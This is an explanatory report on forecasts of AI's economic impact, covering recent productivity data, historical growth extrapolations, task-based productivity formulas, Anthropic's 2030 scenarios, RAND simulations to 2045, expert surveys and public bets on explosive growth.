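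Quarterly productivity figures vary a lot, so a single quarter means little. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The improvement is large, but it only brings growth back to about its 2.2% average since 1947. Growth over the latest year is also almost the same as the average since late 2019. A growing contribution from AI should have raised it, unless something else was weakening.

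Carollo and colleagues, who are Federal Reserve staff, find that AI has had little effect on productivity so far and only small and mixed effects on jobs. They attribute the recent improvement in productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code). Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

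Carollo and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to have large and lasting effects. They think it has the three features of a general-purpose technology: it is spreading widely, leading to related inventions and still improving. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, also accepts that AI has contributed little so far but expects that to change.

Alex Imas reads the data more optimistically. He originally wrote that AI's gains were visible in studies of individual workers but not in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those statistics, he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that they were beginning to show signs of AI. The revision makes his reading more plausible, but national figures cannot separate AI from other causes of higher productivity.

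Comparing industries gives a better test. If AI were the cause, productivity should have accelerated most in information, finance and professional services, where people can use AI for much of their work. Soto and colleagues find that productivity grows faster in these industries than in less exposed ones such as construction and hospitality, but it already did before generative AI, and the trends have changed little since. Their comparison could miss some gains, because statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so a fall in prices can look like a fall in output.

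### Whether AI will spread faster

AI could spread faster than earlier technologies for several reasons. Most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need, whereas a factory that switched to electricity needed wiring and motors. New versions reach every customer at once. AI can also help companies adopt it by writing the software that connects it to their systems, sorting old records and answering employees' questions. The White House chapter argues that change could be very rapid because many measures of AI's progress double every few months.

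New companies could avoid much of the cost of reorganisation by building their work around AI from the start, but they would still need time to win customers. If such companies had 1% of sales and doubled their share every two years, they would take about 11 years to reach 50%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that change will be slower. They place AI alongside electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI models, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Models can improve in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to take decades to change jobs, rules and habits. They expect adoption to be particularly slow where mistakes could be dangerous, as in medicine.

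The disagreement is largely about what causes the lag. AI that could write and connect software instantly would cut a ten-year lag to five years if that work accounts for half of it, but only to nine if it accounts for a tenth. A hospital or a bank also has to decide who is responsible for errors, satisfy its regulator and persuade its staff to use the technology, and better software does little to speed up these steps.

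More capable AI could make some of this reorganisation unnecessary. A company that uses AI for part of an accountant's job has to redesign the job, but it could hand all its accounts to a reliable AI much as it would to an outside firm. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore weaker for AI that can take over whole assignments than for AI that helps with parts of a job. Even the more capable AI could not take over physical work without robots.

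Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI use to be wide but shallow at this stage, but a much faster spread could also begin this way. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity in the industries most exposed to AI pulls further ahead of the rest. That would be early evidence that companies have begun to turn their use of AI into higher output.

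## Models that put numbers and dates on AI growth

At the low end of published models of future growth, AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year. This estimate multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by how often people use it for them and how much it saves each time. At the high end, world output becomes infinite around 2047. This projection extends past accelerations in growth into the future and makes no assumptions about AI.

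### Extending past accelerations

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, but the curve fitted the past well. In it, the growth rate rises with population, so each doubling is faster than the last, as in the singularity models of automated research. The prediction failed because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as Roodman recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

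Michael Kremer extended the approach in 1993 to a million years of population estimates and gave it an economic explanation. More people have more ideas, which improve technology. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, and they had still more ideas. A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out in a comment that this fits the data until about two centuries ago, when people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Kremer adjusted his model to allow for the change.

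*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides history into periods of steady growth based on hunting, farming and industry, instead of fitting one accelerating curve. In each period, world output multiplied by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than in the period before. On Roodman's figures, world output rose about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, so the industrial period might need only one or two more doublings to multiply output as much as the earlier periods did.

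Hanson concluded that the record weakly suggests a new period within the next century, in which output would double in days. His June 1998 message *Long-Run Growth Trends* gives a more cautious range, with a transition within about 50 years and a doubling time between one month and four years. Even doubling in four years would mean growth of 19% a year, nearly ten times today's 2% in rich countries. But there have been only two earlier transitions, which is very little evidence about how fast a third would be or when it would come.

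Roodman's model is the most thorough of these extrapolations. In its simplest form,

growth rate of world output = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. It reaches $500 trillion in 2037, about ten times the level of 2007, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

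Those two values imply that B is about 0.56. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 47%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long as the last. On this curve, growth passes 30% a year around 2040 and output becomes infinite in 2047.

Real history includes plagues, wars and depressions, so Roodman also built a version with random shocks and simulated 10,000 paths. The median date for infinite output is still 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an essay by one of his colleagues, reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. Growth that fast would be explosive by the usual definition and would meet every other growth threshold for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

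Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He does not expect output to become infinite. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) keeps the median date at 2047 and contrasts it with a more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will have less catching up to do.

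### Poor early data and slower recent growth

The early data are weak. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC, $1.6 billion, multiplies an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 each, and the next figure comes 5,000 years later. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one modeler conceded that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate. If growth was roughly constant until 1500, which Davidson accepts is possible, the record contains one large acceleration instead of a continuous one, and a single acceleration is a poor basis for predicting the date of the next.

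Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to data before a given date and comparing its simulations with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low compared with the simulations. The model therefore underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth.

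The gap has widened since he published. His simple curve implies that world output will grow by about 9% in 2026, roughly three times the 3.2% that the OECD projects. The curve is already a poor guide to the present, although one year cannot refute the full model, because its random shocks allow for slow periods.

Population offers a good explanation for why the growth rate of world output stopped rising around 1960. Davidson attributes both the long acceleration and its end to the feedback between output and population, which weakened once families became richer and had fewer children.

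AI could restore the feedback if extra output funded more AI workers and researchers. The historical curve therefore somewhat supports the idea that growth can accelerate again, but it doesn't support a particular date. The 2047 date comes from data on centuries when people did all the research, and it doesn't take computers into account.

### One formula, two very different results

The second method starts from the tasks that people do today. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu published an estimate of how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in a paper of their own that year:

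TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour share

The formula is based on Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of an economy's costs and becomes 27% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.27% more with the same resources. Adding up these gains across all tasks gives the total. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side.

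| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The tenfold difference comes from disagreements over several inputs, which each seem modest but are multiplied together in the formula. Replacing only Acemoglu's share of exposed tasks with Aghion and Bunel's raises the gain from 0.66% to 2.0%. Also using their share of tasks worth automating raises it to 4.3%, and adding their cost saving raises it to 6.4%. The labour share accounts for the rest.

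Companies still use AI for far fewer tasks than either set of assumptions implies. Acemoglu's inputs imply that they will use it for about 4.6% of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30%. Korinek and colleagues estimate that the share was about 1.4% in mid-2026, though they define a task slightly differently. Use would have to roughly triple to reach Acemoglu's figure and grow about twentyfold to reach Aghion and Bunel's.

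Spread over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate amounts to an extra 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year, and Aghion and Bunel's to an extra 0.68. An increase as small as Acemoglu's would be hard to detect in national statistics. Aghion and Bunel's is larger than Britain's entire TFP growth between 1830 and 1856, which was 0.46% a year, so it matches the Industrial Revolution in speed. But it would raise American TFP growth only from about 1.2% to 1.9%, well short of the threefold to fivefold increase that some economists require for transformative AI.

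The formula is least reliable for the largest changes. It counts only AI's cost savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster research. It also estimates only the gain in TFP. GDP can rise further if higher returns lead companies to invest in more machines and buildings.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues, extends this method to investment, wages and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. The paper compares three paths for the US economy up to the start of 2030 with an economy without AI that grows by 2% a year. It assigns no probabilities to the three paths.

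The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest are in other occupations, such as building and driving. AI directly affects only the first group. It augments some of their tasks and automates others, and the income from an automated task goes to the owners of the AI. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so bottlenecks limit output.

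The scenarios differ mainly in five inputs.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The gains in the third row mean that AI makes a task 35% more productive in the modest scenario, 57% in the substantial one and 123% in the extreme one. Shares of tasks are weighted by the wages workers earned from them before AI.

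Some inputs are based on current data, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. AI affected an estimated 14% of tasks in mid-2026, based on people's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Workers used AI an estimated 10% of the time on those tasks, based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. People already hand the whole task to AI in about half of the conversations on Claude's website, and companies do so in about three-quarters of the uses they build into their own software. Between 1987 and 2017, new tasks for workers appeared about half as fast as machines took over old ones.

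The gain per task is especially uncertain. The starting values of 0.30 to 0.45 come from workplace trials, but an estimate based on conversations with Claude is 1.6, which means nearly five times the productivity on a task. Using 1.6 in the substantial scenario would raise the simple estimate of the TFP gain from 3.2% to 11.5%.

### Checking the productivity gains by hand

With a labour share of 60%, the formula gives these gains in TFP compared with an economy without AI:

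- Modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.7%
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%
- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 14.4%

The full model gives 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. The last figure is lower than the simple product because spending shifts away from tasks that become cheaper (the Baumol effect).

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI also attracts investment. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI, which adds roughly 5.4 percentage points to output, given capital's weight of about 0.42. TFP adds 3.1 points and higher unemployment subtracts about half a point, for a total of just over 8% in the model.

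| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (% a year) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| GDP compared with no AI (%) | 0 | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| TFP growth (% a year) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Labour share (%) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment, all workers (%) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (%) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
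| Pay in cognitive occupations compared with no AI (%) | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Pay in other occupations compared with no AI (%) | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |

The growth rates are logarithmic changes over the final year only, the twelve months to the start of 2030. At low rates these are close to ordinary percentage increases, but 15.4% corresponds to an ordinary annual increase of 16.6%. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 40% between mid-2026 and 2030, an average of about 10% a year.

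Growth of 15.4% requires companies to use AI for 30% of all tasks by 2030, up from 1.4% in mid-2026, a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. The substantial scenario needs an eight- to ninefold increase, and the modest one about a threefold increase. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, says the extreme scenario would probably need both rapid adoption and AI that improves itself. Some economists who reviewed the paper thought it was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

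### Which scenarios match the Industrial Revolution

In the modest scenario, AI changes the growth rate very little. Income per person grows faster than it did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, but it would do so without AI too.

Growth in the substantial scenario would exceed the 4.7% reached in the best year of the late-1990s boom. The increase from 2% to 5.4% is less than threefold, and TFP growth would slightly more than double. Neither meets the usual thresholds. If this growth continued, output per person would rise by 80% in about 12 years, as much as it rose in Britain between the 1750s and the 1850s. Only a small part of that rise would have happened by 2030.

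Under extreme change, growth is nearly eight times as fast as without AI, which exceeds the fourfold acceleration in British GDP per person. TFP growth of 7.3% also passes the threshold of three to five times its normal rate. Output doubles in about four and a half years, but growth remains below Cotra's range of 20 to 30% a year and the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Both benchmarks refer to world output, while the model covers only the United States.

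The extreme scenario comes very close to meeting one of Karnofsky's conditions for transformative AI, which is that AI can do the work that earns more than half of all wages. In this scenario, AI affects tasks that previously earned exactly half of all wages, although a worker still does the task in a tenth of its use.

### How a shortage of capital lowers wages

Total pay hardly changes in the extreme scenario, even though the economy is a third larger. Workers receive 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large, which is about 60% of what GDP would have been without AI and the same amount they would have received then. All the extra income therefore goes to the owners of capital. Pay also shifts between workers, because displaced cognitive workers compete for fewer jobs while other kinds of labour become scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore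 cognitive workers' income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off.

Average wages depend on how easily companies can build more AI systems, data centres and other capital. To a first approximation, workers and owners divide the TFP gain between them:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital = TFP gain

The rental price of capital is the cost of using a machine or building for a year. If companies could build unlimited capital at an unchanged rental price, workers would receive the whole gain. In the substantial scenario, wages would then rise by 3.2% divided by 0.6, or 5.4%. In the main version of the model, extra demand raises the rental price by 4.6%. This uses up 1.8 of the 3.2 points, and the remaining 1.4 points raise wages by about 2.4%, close to the full model's 2.1%.

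If capital is harder to supply, its rental price can rise so much that wages fall. The paper measures how easily capital can be supplied with an elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by 1%.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Wages, substantial (%) | Wages, extreme (%) | GDP, extreme (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | −9.2 | +21.3 |
| 3 (main version) | +2.1 | +9.7 | +32.4 |
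| 6 | +3.7 | +18.3 | +37.2 |
| Unlimited | +5.6 | +30.1 | +43.3 |

All figures compare 2030 with AI to 2030 without it. With an elasticity of 1, average wages in the extreme scenario would fall below even today's level, although GDP would be 21% higher than without AI.

The main value of 3 is fairly optimistic for such a short period. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it implies more investment than five years of saving at historical rates would fund. They chose it because investors worldwide pay for computing capacity and companies can build that capacity in a year or two. Shortages of memory chips or electricity would make a lower value more realistic.

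Wages can also fall when AI takes over many tasks without doing them much more cheaply. One variant combines the use of AI and gain per task from the substantial scenario with the automation, slow job searches and lack of new tasks from the extreme scenario, and assumes an elasticity of 1. In this variant, GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income is lower by 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain in GDP.

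### How lost jobs become unemployment

A displaced office worker in the model can look for another office job or move to a different kind of work, but moving is difficult. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find work crosses between office jobs and other work. An hour spent looking for a different kind of work is calculated to be only 17% as effective as an hour spent looking for a familiar one. The modest scenario keeps this figure, but the other two lower it to 8% and 4%, because many people would be searching at once and managers and professionals already cross over less often than sales and office staff.

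The speed at which pay adjusts determines how much of workers' loss comes from unemployment and how much from lower pay. In the main version, pay moves half of the way each year toward the level at which everyone could find work. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, their pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but their unemployment rate would reach 24%.

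The model does not follow individual workers. It assumes that someone who changes occupation immediately earns the same as everyone else in the new one. In reality, people who lose their jobs often earn 10 to 20% less when they find another, so the paper probably understates how much some workers would lose, even where its averages are right.

### What the scenarios leave out

Some omissions make the growth figures too low. The model leaves out rapid progress in robots, so AI cannot take over physical work, which is largely why the authors stop at 2030. It also leaves out most of the feedback between AI and research. In the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because a bigger economy funds more research but the new ideas do not improve AI. The authors include AI's improvement in the assumed gain per task. Several reviewers thought the model might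 underestimate how much AI could accelerate technology.

Other omissions could make the model overestimate growth. Companies in the model can always sell what they produce, so falling wages and rising unemployment never cause a slump in demand. The model also has no financial crises, government responses or catastrophes. However, it leaves out the demand created by building data centres, which could raise growth for a time.

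These gaps matter more for the extreme scenario than for the modest one, in which AI changes little. If 18% of cognitive workers were unemployed and wages' share of national income had fallen by 15 percentage points, there would probably be political conflict and weaker consumer demand, both of which could change how fast companies adopt AI.

### What Americans' expectations imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and how widely people would use it. They also asked how much time AI would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

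The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of what it can do. Opinions vary widely. About 39% expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40% think it never will. Around 30% expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

Running the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030 gives a median result of 5.3% annual growth and 4.6% unemployment, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of results has growth between 3% and 10% a year. Anthropic places about one in ten respondents near the extreme scenario.

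The 5.3% growth figure combines Americans' answers about AI with the model's assumptions about how easily capital expands and how many new tasks appear. The survey did not ask them to forecast growth. The list of tasks may also exaggerate what people expect. Answers based on it imply that AI will be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but when the survey asked workers in cognitive occupations about their own jobs, the median answer was 27% of their hours. Using the 27% figure would put AI's capabilities slightly below those in the modest scenario.

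### RAND's simulations to 2045

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, looks further ahead. The report, from the American research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but never works independently. In "Agent World", AI systems also work as employees and researchers, and output follows

Y = K^0.35 × [A × (human workers + ω × AI agents)]^0.65

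where K is physical capital, A is technology and ω is the number of human workers that one AI agent can replace. Companies create more agents by buying computing power, which becomes 15% cheaper each year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 price. AI agents also speed up the growth of A by doing research.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different inputs. The input ranges are very wide because there is little or no evidence for some of them. In the model, one agent can do the work of one to ten people, spending on new computing hardware ranges from 0.3 to 10% of GDP, and the number of agents that a unit of computing power can run varies a thousandfold. This last input affects the results most.

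| Future | Mean growth, 2025–2045 (% a year) | Median growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI effect | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Tool World | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Agent World | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Sytsma reports that by 2045 Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, and elsewhere gives the ratio as three or nearly four. Over 20 years, the average growth rates of 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World imply a ratio of only about 2.1, calculated as (1.058/1.020)^20. The median rates imply a ratio of about 1.7.

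The larger figure, 3.6, is an average of the ratios in the separate runs, and a few extreme runs raise it, so it describes a typical result poorly. In some runs, Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would by itself add one to the average of all 1,000 runs.

Average growth of 5.8% a year would triple output by 2045. Even after allowing for population growth, this exceeds the rise in British output per person between the 1750s and the 1850s. But 5.8% is about three times the growth rate without AI, which falls short of a fourfold or tenfold acceleration. In Tool World, AI adds only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, too little to match the British rise or either acceleration.

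Explosive growth appears only in some runs. By 2045, Agent World's annual growth rate is at least 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's in runs where AI agents make up at least 90% of researchers, but the difference is small where they make up less than a quarter. Much of the average growth over 20 years comes late, because the two economies usually take 10 to 15 years to diverge.

Agent World's assumptions deliberately favour growth. Its AI agents are safe and at least as productive as people, they can replace any worker, and the economy adjusts without unemployment or political resistance. Sytsma also sets no explicit limit on electricity, and notes that growth would probably be much lower if AI and human workers depended on each other. Tool World still grew slightly faster than Agent World in about 2% of the runs, in which AI agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

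## What forecasters, bettors and markets expect

Economic models show what would follow from assumptions about AI, but most don't include the probability that those assumptions are true. Surveys, bets and market prices are better evidence of what people believe. The typical economist in a detailed recent survey expects US growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2050. By contrast, the odds in a public bet imply a 20% chance that US output per person will grow by 15% in a single year before 2034.

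### A survey of economists and AI experts

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey. They forecast average US growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, periods the study labels 2030 and 2050.

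They also read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030, gave the probability that each would be the closest match to reality, and forecast growth under each. An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table shows the economists' answers.

| AI progress by 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Average probability (%) | Median growth, 2025–2029 (% a year) |
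|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6 | 2.0 |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; robots wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4 | 2.6 |
| Rapid | Better than any freelance programmer or paralegal; robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0 | 3.3 |

The next table compares the groups' median growth forecasts, in percent a year.

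| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Economists are much less certain about growth if AI progress is rapid. In that case, their 80% range for 2045–2049 is 1.0 to 7.0% a year. Even the top of that range is below 8%, which would be a fourfold acceleration from 2%, and far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

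Growth of 3.5% a year would still be high for the United States, which last averaged more than that over a decade from 1992 to 2001. By 2050, it would make the economy about 25% larger than in the economists' main forecast.

The economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to the time companies take to adopt new technology. They also mentioned ageing populations, lower immigration and trade wars. Some thought rapid progress could reduce GDP if it caused unrest or led many people to stop working. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure by then, since statisticians might not count production in space.

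### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

The groups largely agree about how fast AI will progress. Economists put the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, AI experts at 62%, the public at 59% and superforecasters at 55%. They differ more about how rapid progress would affect economic growth, with forecasts for 2045–2049 ranging from 3.5% to 5.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern among the economists when it broke down the variance in their growth forecasts for 2025–2029. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth at a given pace of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about the pace.

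The last figure is small because most economists think even rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them give rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more. Raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. Forecasts of growth under rapid progress vary far more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

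This method probably understates disagreement about AI. It combines slow and moderate progress into one category, so it counts disagreement over which is more likely as disagreement about economic effects. That matters little for 2025–2029, because the median forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points. The later forecasts have a larger problem, because two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI in 2050. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards them.

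The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, that people disagree mainly about future AI rather than economics. Both conclusions may be right for the people they describe. The survey compares economists who mostly expect modest effects, whereas Cunningham also tried to explain why some people in the AI industry expect much larger ones.

### How AI progress in 2026 affects the 14%

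The 14% probability economists gave to rapid progress is somewhat dated, and for programming and research it now looks too low. In February 2026 a separate panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than respondents in this survey did. METR has since found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic estimates that robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, which is far from the rapid scenario and a reason to doubt it. But respondents were choosing the closest match overall, so the rapid scenario could still be the closest if office work and research progressed rapidly but robots fell short.

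Greater confidence in rapid AI progress would not by itself change the economists' growth forecasts much. If they raised its probability from 14% to 50% and kept their other views, their expected growth for 2045–2049 would rise from about 2.5% to 2.9%. Consistent with this, the February panel thought rapid progress more likely but made very similar economic forecasts. Evidence that AI was raising output in many industries would probably change economists' forecasts more than further gains in AI's abilities would.

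### Double-digit forecasts

Some leaders of AI companies expect much faster growth. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). That requires growth of 12 to 15% a year.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" around 2028. The economists Wachter and Wachter treat this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, which would add $52 trillion a year, about 1.6 times current US GDP. Amodei did not forecast this figure himself, and it assumes that every AI worker would find work as valuable as a person's.

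Published estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth rarely reach double digits. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates from 2023 to 2025, 12 of which are below three percentage points. The exceptions are a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, with growth of about 18% a year, and Epoch AI's GATE model, with 30%.

Neither exception is a plain prediction. Korinek and Suh's figure assumes that AI can do all work within 20 years. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, partly because he thought such growth would take longer.

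Company leaders' views may also be unusual within their own industry. The Forecasting Research Institute chose AI company staff at random, and 27 of them are among the AI experts whose median forecast is 2.5% for 2025–2029. But only about 3% of the experts it contacted completed the survey, so this group may not be typical either.

### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Many well-known AI forecasts give no economic growth rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65%.

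Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence was about 2028 in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Four years earlier it was about 2060. Dates that move this much are a weak basis for long-term plans, though so far they have mostly moved earlier.

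A forecast of AI's abilities does not determine a forecast of growth. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2028 and a ten-year adoption lag would date the main economic effects to the late 2030s, roughly the same time as someone who expects it in 2035 but thinks companies could use it almost at once. The survey's economists expect only modest growth even two decades after AI becomes better than people at most tasks.

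### The bet on 15% growth by 2033

In August 2026, five people bet on whether US output per person would grow by at least 15% in any single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on fast growth. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

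The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. This excludes rebounds from recessions. The terms count only human beings as people, in case official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, US growth is 16.6% in the year to the start of 2030, which would probably settle the bet nearly four years early. Growth in the substantial scenario would be far too low to settle it.

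At these odds, the fast-growth side gains $4 for every dollar it risks, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. If each side cared only about its expected winnings, MacAskill and his partners would put that chance above 20%, and Moll and Ho would put it below. The 20% figure comes from odds that five people accepted, not from trading in a large market.

### Why the odds may understate belief

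Money is usually worth less to people who are already rich. If a boom makes everyone richer, the fast-growth side would receive its winnings when it needed them least. Suppose that a dollar in a boom is worth m times as much to a bettor as a dollar without one. Betting on fast growth at these odds then breaks even when

probability of a boom = 1 ÷ (1 + 4m)

If m is 1, this gives a break-even probability of 20%. If the bettor would be twice as rich in a boom and would then value each dollar half as much, m is 0.5 and the break-even probability rises to 33%. Doubling is plausible because growth would probably build up before it reached 15%. In the earlier example, where growth rises by two percentage points every year, the economy is nearly twice its 2025 size by 2033.

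The same reasoning applies to the sceptics, who would pay only if they had become richer too. With m at 0.5, they could put the chance of a boom as high as 33% and still accept the bet. The odds may therefore understate how likely both sides think a boom is.

The size of this effect is hard to judge. A bettor with small savings might value a dollar more in a boom if their job disappeared. MacAskill's winnings would go to charities working on AI safety or other large risks, which might need money more urgently if AI were advancing that fast. The stakes rise with consumer prices, which protects bettors against inflation but not against a dollar mattering less to them as they get richer.

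### Earlier bets on AI and growth

The economist Bryan Caplan tried to deal with this problem in an earlier bet with Matthew Barnett, who later helped build GATE. Barnett wins if world output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak before 2043. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that they set the stakes in shares because $2,000 would be trivial by then if Barnett were right.

If Caplan loses, he pays whatever $2,000 invested in large American companies in July 2023 is then worth. If Barnett loses, he pays the equivalent for $500. The implied probability is again 20%. If share prices rose in proportion to people's incomes, the stakes would matter just as much to the bettors, so rising incomes would no longer make the odds understate Barnett's confidence. Barnett made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, which Barnett also wins if world energy use jumps by 30%.

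Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks to prevent such growth. He thinks the hardest to remove are political, such as building permits that take a decade to obtain.

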